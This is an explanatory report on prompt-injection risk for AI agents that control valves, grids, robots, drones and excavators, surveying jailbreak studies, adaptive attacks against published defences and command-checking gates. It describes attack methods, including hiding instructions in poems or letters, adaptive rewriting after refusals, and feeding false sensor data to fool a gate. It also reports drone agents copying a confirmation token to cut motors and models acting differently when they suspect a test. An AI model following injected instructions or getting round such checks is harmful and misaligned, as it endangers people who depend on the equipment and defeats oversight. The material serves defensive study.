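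ARGUS, like any gate that blocks an action until a check succeeds, lets an attacker block the action by making the check fail. An attacker who can disable the pressure feed can no longer get valve 12 closed without a check, but can prevent the assistant from closing it at all. The crew can wait if the joint is only leaking, but every minute of delay adds to the danger if the main has burst and is flooding a trench with people in it.

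"Refuse when unsure" is therefore a safe rule only for steps where doing nothing is safe. The utility has to decide in advance, for each step, what happens if a check is unavailable. For valve 12, it could accept a reading by phone from the technician at the hospital, and name an engineer who may order an emergency closure without a reading. Staff should also be able to close the valve by hand, because an attacker who has stopped the assistant may have stopped it for the rest of the night.

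## What black-box tests show and hide

An outsider who plants a sentence in a work order, or makes the utility's pressure feed fail, usually cannot look inside the model. Security papers call this a black-box attack. A defender can also treat the model as a black box, with very different consequences.

Black-box access limits attackers because they cannot see the model's weights or internal state. Under the untrusted-model assumption, the defender plans for a model that may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This overstates the power of most real attackers, because the defender plans as if every injection works.

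A safety claim that assumes the attacker has limited access to the model can fail when the attacker learns more. If the claim instead assumes that the model can't be trusted, it still holds when the attacker learns more or the model is replaced. For example, if the utility's gate blocks any command to close valve 7 or valve 12 while the other is closed, the hospital keeps its water whichever model proposes the command. Stolen weights might help an attacker write a better injection, but the utility has already planned for injections that work.

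Taken literally, the assumption covers only malicious instructions, but the models that chose an overly powerful tool after a temporary error had received none. It is safer to assume that the model may propose any command for any reason. The same gate applies whether or not the model has received malicious instructions.

The assumption is most useful where ordinary software can check the result. A gate cannot detect that a summary omits an important warning, and it can detect a false pressure rating only with a second source. For such outputs, the utility depends partly on the model's own resistance to attack, so the utility needs test results. Most published results come from black-box tests.

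### How much the attacker may know

Papers disagree about how strong an attacker to assume. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) tested security filters against attackers with black-box access. It left out attacks that use the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output, because such attacks take expertise and computing power. It also cited earlier work that found most real attacks on machine learning to be primitive. Assuming a weaker attacker is sensible when choosing a filter for a shop's chatbot, but a water network may attract attackers with more money and patience.

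Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, assume instead that the attacker has ample computing power and may know how the defence works. They want to measure the strength of the defence, not the limits of a particular attacker. They distinguish three levels of access:

- white-box access, which includes the weights, internal states and gradients
- black-box access with scores, where the attacker also sees the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs
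- black-box access to the generated text alone

The resident at the utility's public chat sees only generated text, and the contractor usually does not see even that.

### Three commercial models under the same tests

Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o only through their public interfaces. Schwarz also ran a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, locally to study the effects of formatting and of how text splits into tokens. The tests took place between 20 August and 10 September 2025, with the providers' default settings, no tools and a new session for each trial. Most experiments had 100 trials per model, or 50 if they needed several turns.

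The paper describes 41 patterns in which a model infers an instruction from text and then treats it as authorised. The instruction may be in code, scattered through the letters of an ordinary paragraph or written as a poem. Nine patterns are purely conceptual, including the two about agents and physical systems. For 26 patterns, Schwarz gives rates that can be compared across the three commercial models.

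The experiments use five measures. "Decode success" means the model worked out the hidden instruction. "Interpretation escalation" means it then wrote code or a concrete plan for a sensitive task. "Policy override" means it behaved as if it had permission, and most experiments record an override whenever escalation occurs. "Policy deviation" covers inconsistent behaviour, such as doing more than the prompt allowed. The fifth measure counts refusals and safe redirections.

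The table gives the escalation rate for the first four patterns and the override rate for the last two.

| Pattern | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about deleting files, with a request for the script it describes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A request for a phishing email with the key word misspelled | 77% | 97% | 99% |
| A request for keystroke-recording software, hidden in the letters of a text | 81% | 11% | 7% |
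| An instruction buried in filler | 79% | 2% | 35% |
| A familiar template that implies an action | 88% | 0% | 7% |
| A rule the user declares for the whole session | 32% | 100% | 0% |

No model was the most resistant to every pattern. Ten of the 26 patterns worked more than half the time on all three models. Another seven worked more than half the time on one model but at most 10% of the time on another. A buyer would choose GPT-4o and avoid Gemini after testing only the session rule, but would do the opposite after testing only the buried instruction.

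The framing of the request also mattered. The models went beyond decoding an encoded sentence in 35%, 8% and 24% of trials when Schwarz presented it as a riddle, but in none of the 300 trials when he presented it as part of a code analysis.

Schwarz concludes that the models share architectural weaknesses and that each provider's safeguards affect how often those weaknesses lead to harmful output. The differences between providers are too large to be due to chance. However, Schwarz acknowledges that a test through a public interface cannot separate the effects of the model's training from those of a filter the provider runs alongside it.

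There is weaker support for his "paradox of improvement", the claim that models better at decoding hidden instructions are also more likely to act on them. In the keystroke test, GPT-4o decoded the instruction more often than Gemini (86% against 77%) but acted on it less often. The 100% rates for the poem may also overstate the danger, because writing a script that deletes files is often ordinary programming help.

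### What this can establish about a deployed system

A successful attack in a black-box test shows that the tested model could produce a particular output with the settings used at the time. It does not show how often the attack would succeed against the utility's assistant, which has its own system instructions, retrieved documents, tools and gate. The models Schwarz tested had no tools, so their output could not trigger any action. Providers also update models and filters without notice, and Schwarz describes his results as a snapshot.

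An attack that fails in every trial may still succeed later. If a model resists an attack in all 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate still extends to 3.7%. That interval applies only to the wording tested, and the riddle and the code analysis show how much a different wording can change the result.

A black-box test is more informative when it covers the whole system. The utility could connect its assistant, retriever and gate to simulated valves, submit hostile work orders and count the commands that reach the valves. It would not need the model's weights. It should record the model's version and repeat the test whenever the provider, the prompt or a plug-in changes.

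### Feedback, transfer and private copies

The access limit gets weaker each time the attacker sees how the system responds. In a study of jailbreaks of leading models by AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Almost all confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually succeeding within one or two revisions. The study measured harmful text rather than valve commands, but it suggests that even a short refusal can help an attacker.

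Attackers can also develop an attack on one model and use it on another. Natanzi and Tang list this among an adaptive adversary's techniques. Schwarz did not tune his prompts for each provider, and ten patterns still worked most of the time on all three. Transfer is unreliable, but an attacker who can send several messages needs only one to transfer. In the simulated control room, none of the 149 replayed sessions defeated all four crews.

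Open-weight models weaken the limit most, because anyone can download one. If the contractor learns which open-weight model the utility uses, he can run a copy at home, guess at the system instructions, and try thousands of work orders before he submits one. David C's advice to watch for failed tool calls would not help, because the failures would happen on the contractor's computer.

A copy also gives the attacker gradients, but these seem less useful than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. Against one defence, their gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and an attack that saw much less of the model succeeded 98% of the time. A well-known gradient method makes about 256,000 queries to optimise a 20-token phrase. That many queries would be slow and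 conspicuous on the utility's live system, but nobody would notice them on a private copy. The main benefit of a copy is therefore probably that it lets the attacker practise without limit.

The copy would differ from the utility's assistant in its prompt, documents and filters, so an attack that works on the copy may fail on the real assistant. Keeping those details secret helps only somewhat. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that depends on a hidden prompt. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

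### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Each automated attack repeatedly proposes text, scores the system's response, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to write new ones. In the search version, one language model wrote the attacks and another rated them from 1 to 10. This version could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office-style tasks that Ji and colleagues also used.

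The next table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with this search. PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters that look for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
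|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Special markers that separate trusted from untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the model immune. The adaptive attack worked on it in three quarters of the scenarios. Successful searches took few queries, with a median of 13 for Gemini without a defence and 110 for GPT-5 Mini with MELON.

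Training on known attacks was no better as a defense. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the search succeeded 96%.

The markers cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, so Nasr and colleagues' statement that defences based on prompting gave no more robustness than the undefended model is too strong for that model. A larger search might close the gap, as they expect. PIGuard also reduced the attack success rate, but the filter lowered the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

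More than 500 people also attacked the systems in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the people because it combines many people's efforts against one run of the search, but a real system on the internet also faces many people.

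These attackers received more feedback than most outsiders would. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the search received the filters' confidence scores. The contractor gets none of this. The results therefore show that the defences can be broken, but not how long it would take someone limited to one work order a week.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They warn that such defences suit only some tasks. All 12 defences they attacked require a model to resist or recognise hostile text. Designs based on the untrusted-model assumption, such as the gates some researchers have built for power grids and robots, avoid that requirement.

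### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the resident who makes 100 attempts in an evening has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. The contractor who files 52 work orders in a year has a 10% chance. If the chance per attempt is 3.7%, the highest rate compatible with no successes in 100 attempts, the resident's chance rises to 98%. A model can therefore pass a test of 100 attempts and still be likely to fail against a persistent attacker.

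Under the untrusted-model assumption, p is 1 and the number of attempts no longer matters.

The formula can be compared with published results for several Claude models. The first two rows are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the third is from VentureBeat, and the last is from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

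| Model and test | Success with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula's prediction | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

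The formula predicts too much success, especially over many attempts, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty and failed attempts suggest a hard one. Suppose Opus 4.5 were immune in 37% of scenarios and equally vulnerable in all the others. The single-attempt rate of 4.7% would then imply 34.0% after 10 attempts and 63.0% after 100, almost exactly the reported figures. The 37% is derived from the reported figure for 100 attempts, so only the result for 10 attempts tests the idea, and other mixtures would fit too. But if something like this is true, an average doesn't show whether an operator's own system is one of the vulnerable cases, which is what the operator most needs to know.

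Assuming that attempts are independent can also underestimate the attacker's chances, because an attacker who learns from each reply is more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, which under the formula would mean no successes after any number of attempts, yet the adaptive attack usually succeeded. The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit, and a supplier should report measured success rates for several numbers of attempts.

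### Published rates for recent models

Injection attacks now succeed much less often in some tests. Gray Swan's comparison, which Anthropic published with Opus 5, used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces. According to The Space Lab, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times the rate for Opus 5.

OpenAI measured a lower attack success rate for Sol in its own tests. TechRepublic reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The 3.77% and 20.0% figures do not conflict, because the first is for single attempts in OpenAI's test environments and the second allows 15 attempts in Gray Swan's scenarios. Neither figure is the probability of a breach in a real system.

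An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment but succeeded 78.6% of the time through a graphical interface, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on. Digital Applied (2026) reports a later coding test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario, in which an adaptive attacker's success rate was 2.09% against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Adaptive attacks therefore do not always defeat a recent model, at least in coding. None of these tests covers an assistant that reads work orders and proposes valve commands, so such an assistant needs its own test.

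Safeguards around the model have also improved. For agents that use a web browser, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, the rate was 3.7% without safeguards, and no attack succeeded with them in 129 scenarios. The Decoder explains that the safeguards scan incoming text for injections and separately block dangerous actions, and that the Opus 5 result with safeguards applies only when a product setting called Auto Mode is on. A utility that builds its own assistant cannot assume it has the same protection. Without safeguards, the smaller Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, at 0.93%, so a more capable model is not necessarily harder to hijack.

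No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 3%. The strength of this evidence also depends on how hard the attackers tried. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one type of integration. GPT-5 Mini passed that kind of fixed test before an adaptive attacker beat it.

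### Models that suspect a test

Newer models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

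The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse before OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals. An operator therefore cannot assume that an update will resist jailbreaks at least as well as the version it replaces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a note on the alignment tests, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

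None of these findings measures how suspicion affects prompt injection. A model that suspects a test might look harder for hidden instructions, which would make the published rates too low, but that is a guess. The utility can reduce the problem by making its own test look like ordinary work. For example, it could run a new model alongside the old one for a month on real work orders, adding hostile sentences to a few copies and keeping the new model's commands from reaching the valves. This test would still cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

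## Power-grid and robot systems that check the model's commands

An external gate can stop attacks that no tester thought of, because it checks the proposed command and ignores the text that led to it. Two designs from 2026 apply this idea to different risks. TwinGridShield, for power grids, refuses commands that would have physically unsafe results. AuthGuard-R, for robots, refuses actions that the operator has not authorised, even if they are safe. In their main tests, both gates blocked every command they were designed to stop. Those results depend on accurate data and a correctly written mission. In a third study, a similar grid gate approved 95% of unsafe requests when it was fed false measurements.

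### Predicting what a grid command will do

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) considers an agent in a grid control centre that reads tickets, suppliers' documents and notes on alarms. The agent can propose four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, cut off part of the load at one location, or do nothing. The attacker knows the format of these commands and can write text that the agent reads, but cannot send commands to the equipment. For example, a tampered work order might tell the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code.

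Each proposal goes through the same steps:

1. The gate checks the format, including whether the equipment exists and the numbers are in range.
2. It applies the command to a "network twin", a computer model of the grid in its current state, and calculates where the power would flow.
3. It compares the result with a list of limits.
4. If the result is within the limits, the gate releases the command. Otherwise it does nothing, lists the limits that the command would break, and refers the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

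The release rule is

G(x, a) = 1 if a has a valid format and f(x, a) is in S, and 0 otherwise

where x is the grid's current state, a is the command, f(x, a) is the state the twin predicts, and S is the set of safe states. A state is in S if the grid is still connected, no line carries more than its rating, every generator is within its limits, and the load cut off stays within a fixed budget, with a separate budget for critical sites.

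The prediction uses DC power flow, a standard approximation that, despite its name, describes alternating-current grids. It ignores voltage levels and treats the power on a line as proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its two ends:

F = b(θ₁ − θ₂)

where b measures how readily the line carries power. The power entering each point of the grid must equal the power leaving it. This gives a set of linear equations, which a computer solves for the angles and then for the flow on every line.

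Suppose two identical lines, each rated for 70 MW, carry 50 MW each to a town. Opening one of them puts all 100 MW on the other. A format check allows the command to open a line because its format is valid, but the twin predicts the overload and the gate blocks the command.

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside the safe set, under three assumptions:

- Every request to the equipment passes through the gate.
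- The equipment executes only commands that the gate has released.
- The twin exactly predicts the quantities that define the safe set.

A released command has a predicted state in S, and the third assumption makes the real state equal to the predicted one, so the real state is also in S. Engineers can inspect a control system to check the first two assumptions. The third is never exactly true of a real grid, so the proof is most useful as a list of what the owner has to get right.

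### What the grid test measured

Rafy tested the gate on a standard simulated grid with 14 connection points and 20 branches (lines and transformers). The commands came from a random generator, not a language model. In 500 attacked trials, the generator had an 84% chance of choosing an unsafe command.

| Check | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format check | 421 |
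| Text filter | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The 421 therefore reflects a setting in the generator and is not an attack success rate. The format check stopped nothing because every command had a valid format. The text filter's result also follows largely from the set-up, since the filter looked for visible markers that only two of the four injection styles contained.

The zero is not evidence of safety on a real grid either, because the gate and the safety labels used the same grid model, measurements and limits. Any other result would have revealed a programming error. Rafy acknowledges this and treats a second experiment, in which the gate's data were wrong, as the main test of robustness. The next table shows the share of unsafe commands that the gate accepted.

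| Size of the error | Load measurements wrong | Line ratings too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Rating errors look much worse partly because they were all in the same direction, whereas the load errors were random and could offset each other. In the example of the two lines, suppose the database rates each line at 110 MW when the line can carry only 88 MW. The gate would then let the agent put 100 MW on one of them.

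An owner can allow for this by entering lower ratings than the database gives. If no rating is more than 20% too high, reducing them all by 20% removes the danger, but the gate will then refuse some safe commands, and the experiment did not measure how many.

The release rule could also block helpful commands in an emergency. If two lines are overloaded and each needs its own command, the first command relieves one line but still leaves the grid outside the safe set, so the rule blocks it. A real gate would need an exception for commands that reduce an existing danger, and an attacker might try to exploit that exception.

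### A safe delivery to the wrong station

Some harmful commands break no physical limit. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot whose operator asks it to take a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The language model that plans the robot's movements treats the notice as an update and plans a route to Station 103.

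The route involves no collision or excessive speed, so nothing in it would trigger a safety gate, but the medicine goes to the wrong station. The robot cannot determine whether the notice is malicious, out of date or true. Chepuri and Srivastava call this kind of attack "safety-compliant mission hijacking". Other forms include picking up the wrong container and switching on a camera that the task does not need.

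AuthGuard-R prevents this by fixing the mission before the robot starts. Software turns the operator's request into a form that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, any numerical limits, and an expiry time. The operator checks the form and signs it with a private cryptographic key. The signature lets the gate verify that the holder of the key approved the form and that nobody has changed it since.

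When the model plans an action, other software converts it into a standard format, and the gate compares each field with the signed mission. The signed destination is Station 101 and the planned one is Station 103, so the gate blocks the action. Like SEAgent, the gate also uses labels that show where information came from. Text from the camera can describe the corridor but cannot change the destination. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission.

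A separate gate checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if both gates accept. The mission also includes a one-time number and the robot's identity, which stop an attacker from reusing the mission or using it on another robot.

To test the design, Chepuri and Srivastava attacked two language models with injected text that tried to change six aspects of a mission, such as its destination or object. They used fixed attacks, with text written in advance, and adaptive attacks, in which a second copy of the model rewrote the text after each response.

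| Model | Attack | Trials in which the model followed the deviation | Deviations refused by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 |

This test is more realistic than one with a random generator because real language models produced the deviations. The large difference between the two models is a more useful finding than the gate's perfect record, which, as with ARGUS, a correctly written gate should achieve. A hospital that relied on the model's own resistance could become far less safe by switching models.

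The test included only seven harmless actions, so it is thin evidence that the gate does not block ordinary work. The test also ended at the planning stage, so no robot moved, even in a simulator.

### What a signature cannot establish

A signature cannot show that a mission is safe or that it matches what the operator meant. In an early run, the gate accepted an improper return to base because the mission did not state that the battery had to be low. The gate refused the same action after the researchers added that condition.

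A signature also cannot establish that the robot is where its sensors indicate. If the location system mistakes Station 103 for Station 101, the gate will approve a delivery to Station 103 as a delivery to Station 101. The location system is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the clock, the software that drafts the mission and the software that converts the model's plans.

The drafting software deserves particular care because it may use a language model. An injection that reaches it could put the wrong destination into the form before anyone signs, and an operator who signs 40 similar forms a day may not notice the mistake.

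### Both gates at the water utility

Suppose the water utility installs a gate of each kind. The physical gate blocks any command that would leave the hospital or a district without an open feed. The authorisation gate allows only commands in the signed mission for tonight's repair, which covers valves 7 and 12.

| Proposal | Physical gate | Authorisation gate |
|---|---|---|
| Close valve 12 while valve 7 is closed | Refuses, because the hospital would lose its water | Allows, unless the mission also requires valve 7 to be open |
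| Close valve 21 while valve 22 is open | Allows, because the harbour district still has a feed | Refuses, because valve 21 is not in the mission |
| Open valve 7, then close valve 12 | Allows | Allows |
| Isolate a different main, which the operator signed for by mistake | Allows, if everyone still has a feed | Allows |

In the last case, the crew would open a joint on a main that is still under pressure. Neither gate has the information needed to prevent this, but a pressure gauge in the trench would provide it.

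The authorisation gate also limits reasoning-based escalation. An assistant that tries to raise the hospital's pressure by closing valves across several districts can use only the valves that the operator signed for. But the operator has to know in advance which valves the job needs. If the assistant's main purpose is to work that out, the operator must either sign a broad mission, which protects little, or let the assistant plan first and then sign the specific plan. The second option is safer, but it again depends on how carefully the operator reads the plan.

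### A confirmation that the model can give itself

A gate can also require confirmation of dangerous commands. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, built a server between language models and drones that treats the model as an "untrusted commander". It checks every command against the sender's permissions, limits on altitude and speed, and a permitted flying area. If a command is especially dangerous, such as cutting the motors in flight, the server replies with a description of the consequences and a one-time token. The command takes effect only if the client sends it again with the token.

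In simulated flights, an injected message told the models to cut the motors and then climb to 5,000 metres, and gave them a false authorisation code. The server rejected the false code and the climb. But some models kept trying, copied the genuine token from the server's reply, and cut the motors. A model with 4 billion parameters and one with 235 billion both did this.

The token can catch an accidental command, but it cannot stop a model that has adopted the attacker's goal, because the server gives the token to that same model. Fixed limits do not have this weakness. In 110 trials where the request was to fly far outside the permitted area, no drone left it. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the second confirmation should travel through a separate channel, which they have not yet built. At the utility, the operator's approval should likewise go straight from the operator's screen to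 the gate, because an assistant that relays approvals can also fabricate them.

The tests also showed that the server required a token for the command that cut the motors, but not for a mode of its emergency-stop command that did the same thing. Ramos Silva and Burke have since fixed this. Anyone who builds a gate should classify commands by their physical effect, since two commands with different names may do the same damage.

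When flight data is missing or outdated, the server still allows the drone to land, return or hold its position, but refuses take-off and new routes. ARGUS leaves the owner to decide what to allow when a check cannot run, and the server's rule is a reasonable general answer for drones. No such general rule exists for valves, because either an open or a closed valve can be dangerous.

All 29 cases in the project's own set of attacks ended as its designers had specified. Ramos Silva and Burke point out that they wrote both the server and the attacks, so the result is not independent assurance. The system has flown real quadcopters under a human safety pilot, but the attack tests used a simulator.

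### Permission that ends while the machine is moving

A command can be safe and authorised when the operator approves it but not a few seconds later. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a simulated 30-tonne excavator. In their main example, the operator approves dumping soil at a site, then closes the site while the loaded bucket is on its way.

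The system turns each approval into a one-use lease for one exact movement under the current mission, allowing for a small drift in the arm's position. The gate checks the permissions and the arm's position again immediately before the movement starts, then every 10 milliseconds while the arm moves. If the operator withdraws permission, the system calculates a smooth stop and curls the bucket back to hold the soil.

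The researchers first tested the commands alone, with 552 attacks and 120 harmless cases. With no checks, 504 of the attacks started an unauthorised movement. A gate that made its full checks only at approval still let 120 attacks through, because an attacker could substitute another movement or use an approval that was no longer valid. The complete system let no attacks through and allowed all 120 harmless cases. A stricter version, which required the arm to be in exactly the approved position, was just as secure but refused 24 of the harmless cases because the arm had drifted by 4 millimetres.

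The next table shows what happened in simulations with a loaded bucket when the operator closed the site after the movement had begun.

| Response to the closure | Most soil dumped in the closed site | Effect on the machine when stopped in mid-swing |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the last check was before the start | 1.23 m³ | – |
| Freeze the arm at once | 0.24 m³ | Swung back by up to 24.9° and exceeded the drive's normal torque limit |
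| Smooth stop with the bucket curled back | 0.33 m³ | Swung back by up to 0.05° and used 74% of the torque limit |

Freezing the arm spilled slightly less soil than stopping it smoothly but put much more strain on the machine. Both methods kept all the soil out of the closed site if the closure came before dumping began. The simulation paused the excavator for the time the computer needed to calculate the smooth stop, typically 142 milliseconds. A real machine would keep moving during that time, so it might spill more.

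The utility can therefore refuse a command more easily than it can interrupt one. A large valve can take minutes to close, and stopping the motor abruptly could leave the hospital's supply in an unplanned state. The procedure should specify whether to stop, reverse or finish the movement if the operator withdraws approval.

### When the agent and the gate share false data

TwinGridShield becomes less reliable when its data contain accidental errors. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, found on a simulated local grid with 26 solar sites that an attacker who can choose the errors can do much more damage.

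Too much solar power can push the voltage on a local grid above its limit, so the operator caps how much each site may export. In the study, someone asks to raise the caps. The gate resembles TwinGridShield but uses a fuller calculation that includes voltage. The agent and the gate rely on the same estimate of the grid's state. That estimate comes partly from data that the solar sites send through their suppliers' cloud services, and the attacker controls those data.

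Suppose the limit is 1.050 times the normal voltage. The true voltage is 1.044, and the request would raise it by 0.010 to 1.054, which is unsafe. The attacker's data make the estimated voltage 1.038. The agent and the gate both add 0.010, get 1.048, and classify the request as safe.

Grid operators use statistical tests to find measurements that conflict with the others. But a local grid has few meters, so operators have little to compare the solar sites' data with, and small coordinated changes hardly affect the test results. With these tests, the gate still approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Requesting the voltages again from the same cloud services barely helped (94% approved), because the attacker also controlled the second answer.

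Xia's remedy uses customers' electricity meters, which report through a separate channel. For each of four meters near the solar sites, the new gate checks whether

y + Δv ≤ V

where y is the voltage the meter reports, Δv is the rise the twin predicts, and V is the limit. In the example, 1.044 + 0.010 is more than 1.050, so the gate refuses. This check, followed by a small trial change to test the prediction, cut the share of unsafe requests approved to 3.1%. The gate also refused 22% of safe requests, but every request in the test was close to the limit, so it should refuse far fewer in ordinary operation.

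Independent meter readings protect the grid only if the gate lets them overrule the shared estimate. When Xia added the same four readings to the estimate instead of using them in a direct check, the false data outweighed them. The gate approved 31.9% of unsafe requests with the combined estimate and 8.4% with the direct check, when both methods were set to refuse about the same share of safe requests.

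At first, even the new gate had a shared input, because its predicted rise depended on how much power the solar sites claimed to be producing. An attacker who reported that the sites were already near full output made the predicted rise very small and got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the caps that the operator had set, but attacks designed for the corrected gate still succeeded 20% of the time.

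Accidental errors in the grid's records were also hard to catch. If the records assign a solar site to the wrong one of the three electrical phases, the twin and the interpretation of the meter readings can both be wrong. In such cases, the new gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the original.

More agents would not solve this problem. The panel of different models considered for the nuclear control room was meant to protect against a single message that makes every model fail. Even models without shared weaknesses would give the same wrong answer if they all relied on the same false voltage. A second assistant at the utility that reads the same sensor summaries would therefore add little protection against an intruder in the monitoring feed.

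### Agents that checked for themselves

In part of Xia's study, language models did better than the case for gates might suggest. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) read the customers' meters in 89% to 100% of cases, although nothing required them to. When the solar data were false, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests pushed the grid over its limit. A simple program that trusted the estimate approved all 174 requests.

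However, adding a note to the request that verification was not required led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet to approve one after reading meters in the wrong places. Xia's gate blocked all three when applied to the same decisions. The attackers who falsified the solar data had not adapted to the agents' checks, so attackers who did might fool the agents more often.

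In a further test, Xia offered the new gate to Haiku and Sonnet as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in 100%, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. In nearly all the remaining violations, the gate itself was wrong. A compulsory gate is still the better choice for a critical system, because an attacker needs only one case in which the agent skips the check. But once agents use a gate reliably, the owner gains more from improving its measurements than from enforcing its use more strictly.

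### The official advice

CISA and its partner agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings and can give operators false information that sounds plausible. The advice concerns physical safety. The guidance is voluntary and gives no measured error rates. CyberScoop reads it as a call to preserve the safety foundations of operational technology, not as a rejection of innovation.

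A gate can be compatible with this advice, because the model only proposes a command and ordinary software decides whether it is safe. For AI that changes how equipment is controlled, CISA itself suggests safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points where a person can intervene, all of which resemble parts of the gates described here. The remaining disagreement is over how much authority a model may have once a gate is in place.

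Gates are useful because they apply fixed rules, which engineers can test. Human approval is less reliable, because a tired operator may approve a bad proposal that a simple calculation would have blocked. Banning models entirely would lose some benefits, such as the Claude agents' success in spotting false solar data.

The reasons to follow the advice are stronger for safety functions themselves. None of these gates has faced attacks on a working power grid, hospital robot or excavator, and their results depend on data that an attacker may be able to change. A gate also cannot catch an omission. If an assistant leaves falling pressure at the hospital out of its summary, it has in effect made a safety decision without proposing a command. The advice does not clearly separate safety functions from routine operations. For example, opening valve 7 is a routine operation, but it determines whether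 the hospital has water.

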